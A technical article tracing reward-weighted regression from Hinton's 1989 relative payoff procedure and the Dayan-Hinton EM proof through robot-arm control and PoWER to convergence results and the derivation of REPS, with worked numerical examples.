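# How reward-weighted regression travelled from robot learning to language model fine-tuning

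## How refitting a policy to its rewarded actions improves it

Reward-weighted regression is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical scores of its own behavior rather than from correct answers. The system acts many times and records the reward for each action. It then trains on this record by ordinary supervised learning, weighting each action in proportion to its reward, and repeats the cycle. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) described such a procedure for networks of random switches, and *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) proved that under certain conditions it never lowers the average reward. Robotics researchers applied the idea to simulated robot arms in 2007. The same mathematics now underlies several methods for fine-tuning large language models.

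### Policies, rewards and likelihood

A policy is a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For a robot arm, the state might be the positions and speeds of the joints, and the action a set of motor commands. A reward is a number that scores an action. When the system acts many times in a row, the sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Later rewards are often discounted by a factor between 0 and 1. The aim is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. When each trial has only one action, the return equals the reward, and most of what follows needs only that case.

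A language model is also a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response given the prompt, π(y|x). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt x as the situation and the response y as the action. It notes that many fine-tuning methods simplify further by handling each prompt as an independent problem with one reward for the finished response. There are far too many possible responses to list, but refitting only requires sampling responses from the model and computing the probability of any given one, which anyone with access to the model can do.

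Supervised fitting chooses the parameters θ that make the recorded data most probable. In practice, it maximizes the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log π_θ(y|x) over the recorded pairs. Behavior cloning is this procedure applied to a demonstrator's actions. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on human-written responses is behavior cloning, and it uses no reward. It weights every demonstration equally, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues add that good demonstrations are expensive, and that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

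Weighted regression multiplies each example's log-likelihood by a nonnegative weight w and maximizes the sum of w · log π_θ(y|x). An example with weight 2 counts as much as two copies with weight 1, and an example with weight 0 has no effect. If the weights come from rewards, the policy can generate the examples, so no demonstrator is needed.

The proof below also needs a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence from q to p is

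KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

with the sum over all actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and KL(q‖p) generally differs from KL(p‖q). Fitting a policy by likelihood to samples from q amounts to minimizing KL(q‖π_θ), because the two objectives differ only in sign and by a term that does not depend on θ.

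### One small step or a complete refit

The usual alternative to refitting is a policy gradient, and its simplest form is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After each action, REINFORCE changes the parameters by

α (r − b) ∇log π_θ(y),

where α is a small learning rate, r the reward and b a baseline, a reference level that may be zero. Williams proved that with one learning rate for all parameters the average of this update is exactly α times the gradient of the expected reward. The derivation is short, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in a few lines. The gradient of Σ π(y) r(y) is Σ r(y) ∇π(y), and since ∇π equals π ∇log π, this is an average of r ∇log π over actions that the policy itself draws. A batch of samples therefore gives an estimate. The estimate holds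 only at the current parameters, which is why the steps have to be small and why the policy must draw fresh samples after each one.

The expression r ∇log π is also the gradient of a weighted log-likelihood with the rewards as weights, so a REINFORCE step and the first gradient step of a refit have the same direction. REINFORCE then draws new samples, while refitting keeps the same samples and weights until the fit converges. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) made this relation exact in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*. Multiplying the old policy by the reward and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives a reward-weighted distribution. If all returns are positive, a REINFORCE update takes one gradient step to reduce the KL divergence between this distribution and the policy, and a refit finds the policy that minimizes it.

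Suppose a policy chooses among three actions, A, B and C, in a single situation. Each action has a fixed reward, and the policy stores a separate probability for each action.

| Action | Old probability | Reward | Probability × reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.421 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The new probabilities are the products in the fourth column divided by their sum. Mean reward rises from 1.90 to 2.58 in one update. Three further updates bring the probability of C to 0.906.

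Suppose a REINFORCE policy has one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Without sampling noise, one step raises mean reward from 1.90 to 1.94 with a learning rate of 0.1, and to 2.31 with a learning rate of 1. A larger rate does no harm in a problem this simple, but in general the gradient does not show how large a step will still improve the reward. The refit has no learning rate and makes a large change at once. Hinton left open in 1989 whether a change of that size is safe.

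### Hinton's relative payoff procedure

Hinton presented the procedure in a review of learning methods for neural networks. Each connection in the network is a random switch with its own probability of being closed. The switch passes the signal from one unit to the next when closed and passes zero when open. On each trial, the network sets every switch independently at random, runs, and receives a single nonnegative reward for its overall behavior. The network learns by changing the switch probabilities.

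The procedure has an online and a batch version. Online, after every trial with reward R, a closed switch with probability p gains εR(1 − p) and an open one loses εRp, where ε is a small number. Williams later obtained the same rule as a special case of REINFORCE with a baseline of zero. In the batch version the network runs many trials before it changes anything. Each switch probability then becomes the fraction of all reward that arrived on trials in which the switch was closed. If the trials earned 100 units in total, and 70 of these came while a given switch was closed, its new probability is 0.7. In symbols, with s = 1 for a closed switch and s = 0 for an open one,

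new p = E[r s] / E[r].

On average, the online version changes p by ε E[r] times the difference between the batch version's new p and the old one. Both versions therefore move the whole set of switches in the same direction, but by different amounts. Hinton reported that the batch version always worked in practice, but he wrote of its large jumps, "I know of no proof that it hill-climbs in expected reinforcement".

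There was reason to doubt that refitting would improve the policy. Each switch's probability changes according to that switch's correlation with the reward, measured while the other switches keep their old probabilities. But all the probabilities change at once, so two changes that would each help alone could in principle interfere with each other. This interaction is negligible when the steps are small, but it may not be when they are large.

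Hinton also compared the relative payoff rule to natural selection. In a population of binary strings, each new candidate is built by copying each component from a randomly chosen parent. Selection then removes some candidates, and the new frequency of a value at a given position is its share among the survivors. If survival counts as a reward of 1 and removal as 0, this update is the relative payoff rule, with gene frequencies in place of switch probabilities.

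The same pages of the review describe a special case of the later proof. Suppose the goal is to make the network's responses follow a desired distribution, and the reward for each response is its desired probability divided by its current one. Multiplying the current probability by this reward gives the desired probability, so the refit targets the desired distribution directly. Larry Gillick and Jim Baker had told Hinton that the proof for expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm in statistics, could be adapted to show that an information-theoretic distance to the desired distribution is certain to shrink in this case. The proof was not extended to arbitrary rewards until 1997.

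### Why the mean reward cannot fall

Dayan and Hinton showed that the relative payoff procedure increases the mean return even when it makes large changes to the parameters. The argument fits in a few lines. Write p(y) for the old policy's probability of action y, p′(y) for the new policy's, and E[r|y] for the average reward of y, since the reward may be noisy. The old mean reward is J = Σ p(y) E[r|y]. Define a target distribution proportional to p(y) E[r|y]:

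q(y) = p(y) E[r|y] / J.

In the three-action example, q is the last column of the table. The new mean reward is J′ = Σ p′(y) E[r|y]. By the definition of q, E[r|y] equals J q(y)/p(y), and substituting this gives

J′ / J = Σ q(y) · p′(y) / p(y).

The improvement factor is thus an average, under the target, of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Hence

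log(J′ / J) ≥ Σ q(y) log( p′(y) / p(y) ) = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p′).

The right-hand side is positive whenever the new policy is closer to the target q than the old policy was. Refitting selects the policy with the smallest KL(q‖p′) among those the parameters can express. Because the old policy is one of these, the new policy cannot be farther from q than the old one, so J′ cannot be less than J.

The inequality is fairly loose in the example. KL(q‖p) is 0.161 nats and an exact refit makes KL(q‖p′) zero, so the mean reward must rise by a factor of at least 1.17, to at least 2.23. It actually rises to 2.58.

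The argument does not require a perfect fit. The policy improves as long as p′ is closer to q than p was, so a fit that stops early still improves it. This matters for neural networks, where training rarely reaches the best possible fit but usually improves on the starting point. Ghosh and colleagues derived a corresponding bound for policies that act repeatedly in an environment.

It also explains why the switches' separate updates do not undo one another's gains. Independent switches can represent only distributions that are products of one factor per switch, and the target q usually does not have that form. The product distribution p′ that minimizes KL(q‖p′) closes each switch with the same probability as q does, which is E[r s]/E[r], Hinton's batch rule. So although each switch computes its own update, together they solve a single fitting problem, and the inequality applies to its solution.

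### The mapping to expectation-maximization

Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published the expectation-maximization algorithm, or EM, in 1977 as a way to fit statistical models in which some variables are hidden. EM alternates between an E-step and an M-step. The E-step uses the current parameters and the observations to compute the probability of each possible value of the hidden variables. The M-step refits the parameters as if the hidden values were known, weighting each possible value by its probability. The likelihood of the observations never falls from one round to the next.

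EM can be applied to rewards by scaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and treating an action's scaled reward as the probability that it leads to an event called success. The policy's overall probability of success is then its mean scaled reward. Success is the observation, and the action is the hidden variable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was y, given success, is proportional to p(y) E[r|y]. This distribution is the target q. The E-step computes q or, in practice, draws actions from the policy and weights them by their rewards. The M-step is the weighted regression. EM's guarantee that the likelihood never decreases therefore applies to the mean reward. The scaling does not affect q, because the common factor cancels when q is normalized.

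Murphy groups a family of later algorithms under this scheme, most of which set the probability of success to an exponential of the reward. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) restates the guarantee for language models that learn to reason, provided that rewards are positive, the E-step is exact and the M-step does not lower its objective. The paper's algorithm replaces the E-step with a finite sample and the M-step with a single gradient update, so the theorem describes an idealized version of the algorithm.

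### Where the guarantee stops

Hinton had already noted in 1989 that the procedure requires non-negative rewards and enough trials in each batch. Even then, it may settle at a local optimum.

Rewards must not be negative because if some E[r|y] is negative, the target q assigns a negative probability to y and is no longer a distribution. A reward of exactly zero is allowed, but it sets the action's new probability to zero, so the policy never samples the action again and no later reward can bring it back.

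Batch size matters because the proof uses true averages, while the learner has only samples. In the three-action example, a batch of ten actions has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of containing no C. Refitting to such a batch would permanently remove C, the best action. A small gradient step would only lower C's probability a little, and later batches could raise it again. The learner also needs more samples when more decisions share one reward. Hinton compared this kind of learning to a country where all citizens judge how useful their day's work was by watching the gross national product.

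Local optima arise when the policy cannot express the target. Consider a policy that sets two switches independently, with a reward of 4 when both are closed, 3 when both are open and 1 otherwise. If each switch starts with a 0.3 probability of being closed, the mean reward is 2.25. One refit lowers both probabilities to 0.253 and raises the mean reward to 2.31. Every further update raises the mean again, but the policy approaches the setting with both switches open and a reward of 3, rather than the best setting. Had both probabilities started above 0.4, it would have approached the setting with both closed. A policy with a separate probability for each of the four settings would avoid this problem, because the best setting would become more probable in every round. But the number of settings doubles with each switch, so 12 switches would require 4,096 probabilities.

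When a policy acts many times in an environment that involves chance, the target multiplies the probability of each whole trajectory by its return, and so gives more weight to trajectories that were merely lucky. Ghosh and colleagues observe that there may be no policy that can match this target, even if its action probabilities can be set freely in every state. In Murphy's example, conditioning on a lottery win should not change one's estimate of the odds. The proof still holds with trajectories in place of actions, because the environment's probabilities are the same before and after the update and cancel from the ratio p′/p. The problem of lucky trajectories does not arise when a language model answers a single prompt, because all the chance in its response comes from its own sampling.

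### What a constant added to every reward does

The proof guarantees that the mean reward does not fall. It leaves open how much it rises. For an exact refit, Ghosh and colleagues give the answer:

new mean = old mean × (1 + variance / mean²),

where the variance and the mean are those of the reward under the old policy. In the example the variance is 1.29 and the mean 1.90, which yields 2.58 as before. The formula also shows when learning stalls. A policy that almost always takes the same action, and always gets the same reward for it, has a variance near zero and hardly changes, however poor the action is.

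The gain is therefore the variance of the rewards divided by their mean. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the variance unchanged but raises the mean from 1.90 to 11.90. C is still the best action by the same margin, but the update now gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.462, 0.303 and 0.235, and the mean reward rises only to 2.01 once the added 10 is removed. Subtracting 1 from each of the original rewards lowers the mean and so makes the gain larger.

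| Constant added | New probabilities of A, B, C | Mean reward after one update, on the original scale | Updates until C exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.263, 0.316, 0.421 | 2.58 | 4 |
| +10 | 0.462, 0.303, 0.235 | 2.01 | 19 |

A little algebra shows where the constant acts. With a constant c added to all rewards, the change in the probability of action y is

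p(y) (r(y) − J) / (J + c).

The numerator contains each reward's difference from the old mean, which does not change when a constant c is added to every reward. The denominator sets the size of the step, and it grows with c. A large c therefore makes each refit a small step in the same direction, and refitting loses its advantage over a policy gradient with a small step size. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no effect.

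In REINFORCE, by contrast, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update. Murphy shows that this is because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. But the constant can make single-sample gradients noisier. In the example, the average gradient for the score of C is 0.42 with or without the added 10, but its standard deviation rises from 1.39 to 5.39. The baseline b in the update rule can remove the constant. Williams reported a general belief that comparing rewards with an estimate of the expected reward improves performance, although his own analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

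A refit with the raw reward as weight cannot use this remedy unchanged. Subtracting the mean reward would make the weight of action A negative, and the weighted sum that the update divides by would be exactly zero. Subtracting a smaller amount keeps the weights nonnegative only if no reward is below that amount, and in most problems nobody knows the lowest reward in advance.

The level of the rewards matters again when one policy has to serve many situations. Ghosh and colleagues show that the target favors situations with high average reward as well as good actions within each situation. For a language model, this means that a prompt whose responses earn 4 on average gets four times as much total weight in the fit as a prompt whose responses earn 1, even if the responses to the first prompt are all equally good and so give the model nothing to learn. The exponential weights adopted in the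 2007 robotics work remove the effect of a constant added to all rewards, and advantage-weighted regression later used a baseline to handle reward levels that differ between situations.

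## Reward-weighted regression for a robot arm, 2007

In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) adapted Dayan and Hinton's procedure to continuous motor commands and named it reward-weighted regression. They wanted a robot arm to learn the commands that move its hand along a desired path, without an engineer first modelling the arm's mechanics.

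### Controlling a hand through its joints

Engineers usually describe a robot's task by the position of its hand in space, but the motors act on the joints. Operational space control, which Oussama Khatib set out in 1987, converts a desired acceleration of the hand into motor commands. A typical control law is

a = Jᵀ (J M⁻¹ Jᵀ)⁻¹ (b + J M⁻¹ F),

where a is the vector of motor commands and b is the desired hand acceleration minus the part that the joints' current motion already produces. The other terms describe the arm. J relates joint velocities to hand velocities, M describes how the masses of the links resist acceleration, and F contains gravity, friction and other forces that the motors have to overcome.

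Humanlike arms have more joints than most tasks need, so infinitely many commands produce the same hand acceleration, and a control law has to choose among them. Peters, Schaal and two colleagues had shown in 2005 that many known laws choose the command with the lowest cost

(a − a₀)ᵀ N (a − a₀).

Here a₀ is a default command, such as a pull toward a rest posture, and the matrix N determines how heavily each motor's effort counts.

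Operational space control lets an arm give way when it meets resistance, which makes it safer near people, but the method needs accurate values of J, M and F. In *Learning to Control in Operational Space*, Peters and Schaal (2008) illustrated the effect of errors with a robot that has only two sliding joints, whose positions add up to the position of the hand. The model of this robot is correct except for two entries of M, which it sets to 1 with an error of at most 0.5. In theory the hand can still follow its path while the joints make unstable movements that cancel out at the hand. On a physical robot, these movements saturate the motors, and the hand leaves its path. In the robots that Peters and Schaal worked with, hydraulic hoses, cable bundles and complex friction all caused such errors, and modeling each source manually was impractical.

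### What the reward was for

A robot arm can collect its own training data by sending commands to its motors and recording each command, the state in which it was sent, and the resulting acceleration of the hand. Learning a controller then means fitting a function from states and desired accelerations to commands. Every record is a valid example because the learner treats the resulting acceleration as the desired one.

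Ordinary regression on these records fails because it averages commands. Two commands may produce the same hand acceleration in two different postures, while their average produces a different acceleration. Peters and Schaal therefore divided the space of joint positions and velocities into small regions and gave each region its own linear controller. Within a region, hand acceleration depends almost linearly on the command, so the average of several commands that produce the same acceleration also produces that acceleration. An existing regression algorithm found the regions while learning to predict accelerations from commands.

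The solutions in different regions could still be inconsistent. Suppose that the hand's acceleration is the sum of two motor commands and that the desired value is 2. The data in one region contain the commands (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the data in the next region contain (0, 2) and (1, 1). Plain averages give (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Both are correct, but the arm's commands would change abruptly at the border. If the cost is the sum of the squared commands and each example has weight exp(−cost), the averages become (1.12, 0.88) and (0.88, 1.12), which are both close to the lowest-cost solution, (1, 1). The data already showed how to move the hand, so the reward was needed only to make the solutions consistent across regions.

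Choosing the highest-reward command in each state is a reinforcement learning problem with one action per trial, for which many methods already existed. Peters and Schaal considered gradient methods, including REINFORCE, too slow for a robot that learns while it moves. Random search methods such as genetic algorithms can propose commands that are unsuitable for a physical robot. Reward-weighted regression avoids most of this risk because, within a region, it fits an average of commands the arm has already carried out. These arguments came from general experience, and the 2007 paper does not compare the methods experimentally.

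### The algorithm

Dayan and Hinton's proof requires nonnegative rewards, but the negative of a quadratic cost has no lower limit, so no constant can make it positive everywhere. Peters and Schaal instead passed the reward r through a function u(r). They required u to be nonnegative and strictly monotonic, with a constant integral over r from zero to infinity, and they chose

u(r) = τ exp(−τ r), for r > 0.

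This function decreases in r, so the largest r receives the smallest weight. An increasing function could not meet the third requirement, because its integral would be infinite. So r acts as a cost in this formula, although elsewhere the paper defines r as the negative of the cost and maximizes it. The 2008 article is clearer because it computes a cost c and turns it into a reward with a decreasing exponential. The weight is proportional to exp(−τc), which is an exponential of the reward −c at temperature β = 1/τ.

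In the E-step of each round, every recorded command receives the weight

wᵢ = u(cᵢ) / Σ u(cⱼ).

The general formula also multiplies u by the policy's probability of the command. That factor is not needed when the commands are sampled from the policy, because likely commands already occur more often in the data.

In the M-step, the policy is a Gaussian distribution over commands. Its mean is θᵀφ(s), a linear function of features φ of the state s, and its variance σ² sets the amount of exploration. The log-likelihood of a command under a Gaussian is, apart from terms that do not involve θ, minus its squared distance from the mean divided by 2σ². Maximizing the weighted log-likelihood is therefore weighted least squares, which has the exact solution

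θ = (Φᵀ W Φ)⁻¹ Φᵀ W Y.

The rows of Φ are the features of the recorded states, the rows of Y are the commands, and W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. The new σ² is the weighted average squared error of this fit, so exploration shrinks as the high-reward commands cluster.

A Gaussian has a single peak, which can be a serious limitation. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives the example of a task in which the actions −1 and +1 earn a high reward and 0 a low one. The best-fitting Gaussian centers on 0, the worst action. The arm avoids this problem because averages of valid commands remain valid within a region and, with a quadratic cost, the cost of the average of two commands is never higher than the average of their costs.

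### Setting the temperature from the data

The parameter τ decides how strongly the weights favor cheap commands. Peters and Schaal had first derived their method simply as weighted regression and were dissatisfied that this left the parameter open. The derivation through expectation-maximization gave them a rule for it. Choosing τ to maximize Σ wᵢ log u(cᵢ), with the weights held fixed, yields

new τ = Σ u(cᵢ) / Σ u(cᵢ) cᵢ.

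The new temperature 1/τ is the weighted average cost. For three commands with costs 1, 2 and 4 and a starting τ of 0.5, the weighted average cost is 1.70, so τ rises to 0.59 and the weights become 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. As the policy improves and costs fall, the temperature falls too, so the weights still separate good commands from slightly better ones. With a fixed temperature, the weights would become nearly equal.

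Under the rule, adding a constant to every cost changes the weights because it changes τ, whereas at a fixed temperature the constant would cancel out. Adding 10 to the three costs raises the weighted average to 11.70, and the next weights are 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, so the commands are weighted almost equally. The arm's cost has a natural zero, at the default command, but many reward scales have none. The rule also does not limit how far the policy moves in one update. Because τ changes along with the policy, the guarantee from expectation-maximization covers only the average of u, which can rise solely because τ changed.

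The evidence for adapting τ came from one small problem with one-dimensional states and actions. On that problem, adapting τ made learning four times as fast as keeping it fixed and helped avoid local optima.

### Results on simulated and physical arms

Peters and Schaal tested the method on a simulated three-joint arm that moved in a plane and a simulated seven-joint arm modeled on the SARCOS master arm. Each arm first made random movements under a simple controller, which supplied data for the regions and a first policy. The learned controller then took over, with Gaussian noise added to the motor commands for exploration.

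The three-joint arm trained for about two hours of real time and the seven-joint arm for about six. Both learned to trace a figure eight accurately. The three-joint arm's commands were almost identical to those of the exact control law, which the experimenters could compute because they knew the simulator's mechanics. The seven-joint arm's hand followed its path almost as well, but its joint commands were further from the optimum. Peters and Schaal suspected that it needed more training and more careful tuning of the regions. Work on the physical SARCOS arm was still "in progress".

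In the 2008 article, the seven-joint simulation needed only 60 minutes, and a physical robot, a seven-joint Mitsubishi PA-10, appeared for the first time. The robot's task was easier because the controller set joint velocities, which the manufacturer's control box converted into motor forces. The robot learned its controllers while tracing the figure eight, with exploration noise too small to see in the plotted path, and tracked about as well as the standard analytical method. It had found seven of the regions beforehand by moving around its rest posture, and it added five during the task.

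### How exponential weights change the goal

Peters and Schaal wanted the reward transformation to leave the best solution unchanged. If each action has a fixed reward, any increasing function of the reward keeps the same action best. If rewards are random, the transformation can change which action is best, because the refit favors the action with the highest average weight, and the average of the exponentiated reward depends on more than the mean reward.

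Suppose one action pays 0 or 4 with equal chance and another always pays 2.5. The first action has the lower mean reward, 2, but at temperature 1 its average weight is (e⁰ + e⁴)/2 = 27.8, compared with e^2.5 = 12.2 for the second. Repeated refitting would therefore drive the policy toward the first action.

| Temperature | Average weight of the gamble | Weight of the sure 2.5 | Sure reward with the same weight as the gamble |
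|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8 | 12.2 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4.19 | 3.49 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 2.20 |

The method ranks the sure reward above the gamble only at temperatures above about 3.8. At very high temperatures, the exponential is nearly a straight line over the range of the rewards, so the method ranks actions by their mean reward, but the weights are almost equal and learning is slow. Low temperatures make learning fast but also lead the method to favor gambles.

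Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, used a similar example to refute the 2007 claim directly. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, so its mean reward is 2/3. With the weight 3^r, the first action has an average weight of 3 and the second 11/3, so the regression favours the worse action. The flaw did not affect the robot arm, because its reward depended only on the state and the command. It matters when the same action can earn different rewards, for instance when a noisy judge scores it or when later chance events affect the return.

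Researchers call a preference for such gambles risk-seeking. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes the transformation κ exp(κR) of a return R, which is risk-seeking for positive κ and risk-averse for negative κ. The risk-averse version is negative, so it cannot be a regression weight. An exponential weight that is positive and grows with the reward is risk-seeking.

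### PoWER and the ball in the cup

The 2007 method handled one command at a time, each with its own immediate reward. A throw or a swing takes hundreds of commands, and its success is clear only at the end. In *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, Kober and Peters (2010) first extended reward-weighted regression to whole movements by weighting each command with the sum of the rewards that followed it. This version came last of five methods in a benchmark of two simulated reaching tasks, averaged over 20 runs. Two of the methods that beat it were policy gradients of the kind the 2007 paper had dismissed as too slow.

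Kober and Peters put much of the trouble down to exploration. Independent noise in every command makes the updates more variable as the movement gets longer. The arm's inertia also smooths out rapid changes, so much of the noise has no effect on the movement, though it still strains the mechanics. Their own algorithm, PoWER (Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns), adds the noise to the policy's parameters. The command becomes (θ + ε)ᵀφ(s, t), where t is the time within the movement, and because the features φ change smoothly, a perturbation ε bends a whole stretch of the movement. In its simplest form, the update for one parameter is

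new θᵢ = θᵢ + (Σ εᵢ Q) / (Σ Q),

where Q is the reward from that moment to the end of the trial and the sums run over time steps and trials. The parameter moves by the reward-weighted average of the perturbations tried. If perturbations of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 earned 1, 2 and 5, it moves by 1.6/8 = 0.2.

PoWER also reuses earlier trials to save time on the robot. Importance weights correct for the policy having changed since those trials, but they can make the estimate fragile, so Kober and Peters kept only the best trials, roughly as many as the policy had parameters. PoWER learned noticeably faster than the other four methods on the reaching tasks and found a slightly better solution. It differed from the plain extension in both its exploration and its reuse of trials, so the benchmark does not show how much each contributed.

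The hardest test was ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings up a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The robot was a seven-joint Barrett WAM arm with a cup at its end and a string 40 cm long. Each joint's movement had 31 adjustable parameters, 217 in all. A person guided the arm through the movement once, and the robot imitated the recording, but the ball missed the cup by several centimeters. PoWER then improved the movement with the reward

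exp(−100 d²),

where d is the horizontal distance between ball and cup as the ball falls past the rim. If the ball never did so, the reward was zero. The condition that the ball be falling was necessary, because otherwise the robot could have earned nearly the full reward by hitting the cup from below.

The robot first caught the ball after 42 to 45 trials, succeeded regularly after about 75, and caught it every time after 100. It could not have learned this quickly without the demonstration, which took the ball above the rim from the start, so every trial earned at least a small reward and could be weighted against the others. Peters and Kober (2009) called the general approach reward-weighted imitation in *Using reward-weighted imitation for robot Reinforcement Learning*.

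Kober and Peters also tested all five methods on a physical arm that had to swing a heavy pendulum upright with a weak motor. PoWER again did best over three learning runs. Plain reward-weighted regression performed better on the real robot than in simulation. None of the policies learned in simulation worked on the real robot without changes.

### When refitting reaches the best policy

The 1997 proof guarantees that the average reward does not fall, but a policy can stop improving before it is any good. Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under strict assumptions, reward-weighted regression does reach the best possible policy. In each state s, the exact refit is

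new π(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s, a) / V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q over the policy's actions. The weights here are linear in the return, so good and bad luck average out and the method is not risk-seeking.

The proof uses the ratio between two actions' probabilities, which each refit multiplies by the ratio of their Q values. The Q values never fall and cannot exceed a fixed bound, so they converge. From some round on, the probability of an action with a lower limit shrinks relative to that of the best action by at least a constant factor per round, and so goes to zero. In the limit, the policy therefore chooses only the actions with the highest limiting Q values. Such a policy satisfies Bellman's optimality equation, the standard condition for a policy that no other can beat.

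The theorem assumes positive rewards, exact values of Q, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and a policy that can represent any distribution in every state. It excludes nonlinear reward transformations. With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the optimum eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but with continuous actions it can shrink more slowly. Neither the 2007 algorithm nor PoWER meets the theorem's conditions, since both estimate from samples and fit policies of a restricted form, and their robot experiments used exponential rewards.

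Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, studied the same update under another name and worked out how many rounds it needs. They also allowed the starting policy to exclude some actions, in which case the refits reach the best policy among those that use only the remaining actions. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, let D be the initial probability of the best action and E the ratio of the best reward to the second best. The mean reward is then within ε of the optimum after

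log( (1 − D) / (D ε) ) / log E

rounds. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 2 and 4, D is 0.2 and E is 2. For an ε of 0.05, or 0.2 on the original scale, the formula gives seven rounds, and four are in fact enough. When the two best actions are nearly equal, log E is close to zero and the number becomes very large, but a second bound, log(1/D)/ε, then limits it to 33. For problems with many steps and discounted rewards, the number of rounds grows at most as a power of 1/ε that depends on the problem.

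In these formulas, a rare best action adds surprisingly few rounds. If C started with a probability of one in a million, the first bound would rise only from seven rounds to 25. But the formulas assume exact averages. A learner that draws a thousand actions per round would almost certainly miss C in the first round and lose it for good.

Convergence also removes the policy's randomness. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) points out that the optimum of reward-weighted regression puts all probability on an action sequence with the highest reward, whereas some related objectives keep every sequence possible. Exponential weights at a fixed temperature do not prevent this. If rewards are not random, k exact refits multiply an action's initial probability by exp(kr/β) before normalization, where r is the action's reward and β is the temperature. A higher temperature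 therefore only delays this outcome.

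## REPS and MPO: computing the size of each policy change

Each refit loses some of the information from earlier trials, because the improved policy stops taking actions that did badly. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) argued in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* that a learning method should explicitly limit this loss. A policy that switches at once to the best action seen so far improves quickly, but it stops exploring and may settle on a poor solution. This risk is greatest when data are scarce. If the policy has by chance tried only bad actions in some state, a greedy update makes it avoid that state, so it never tries any good action available there.

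Gradient methods reduce this danger by taking small steps. But they usually measure a step by the change in the parameters, and equal changes in the parameters can alter behavior by very different amounts. Sham Kakade proposed a better measure in 2002, and Drew Bagnell and Jeff Schneider showed a year later that it approximates the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over trajectories. The approximation holds only for small steps. Relative Entropy Policy Search, or REPS, can take larger steps because it limits a KL divergence directly.

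### Deriving the tilted policy

In a single situation, the REPS problem is to find the distribution q over actions that maximizes

Σ q(y) r(y), subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ ε and Σ q(y) = 1,

where p is the policy that produced the data and ε is a limit in nats, also known as a trust region. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price to each constraint. With β as the price of divergence and λ as the price of total probability, the expression to maximize becomes

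L = Σ q(y) r(y) + β ( ε − Σ q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) ) ) + λ ( 1 − Σ q(y) ).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero:

r(y) − β log( q(y)/p(y) ) − β − λ = 0.

Solving for q(y) gives p(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1. Hence

q(y) = p(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

This is the tilted policy, and β is its temperature. Peters and Schaal had picked an exponential weight by hand in 2007. Van Hoof, Neumann and Peters point out in *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* that the exponential now follows from the optimization problem.

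The tilted distribution has the highest mean reward of any distribution at the same divergence from p. In the earlier example with three actions, weighting by the raw reward moved the policy 0.161 nats and raised the mean reward from 1.90 to 2.58. The tilted policy at the same distance has a mean reward of 2.59. This gain is tiny, and the larger benefit is that the user can choose the distance.

### Computing the temperature

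The limit ε determines β. Substituting the tilted policy into L leaves a function of β alone, called the dual function:

g(β) = βε + β log Z.

The slope of g at any temperature β is ε − KL(q‖p). If β is too low, the tilted policy moves farther than the limit ε allows and g falls as β rises, while if β is too high, the policy moves less than it could and g rises. The minimum is therefore at the β where the divergence equals ε. Because g is convex, a standard optimizer finds this minimum easily.

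The table shows the example with old probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and a limit of 0.1 nats.

| β | New probabilities of A, B, C | KL(q‖p) in nats | Mean reward | g(β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094, 0.153, 0.753 | 0.739 | 3.41 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 0.264, 0.262, 0.474 | 0.205 | 2.68 | 2.47 |
| 2.81 | 0.331, 0.284, 0.385 | 0.100 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
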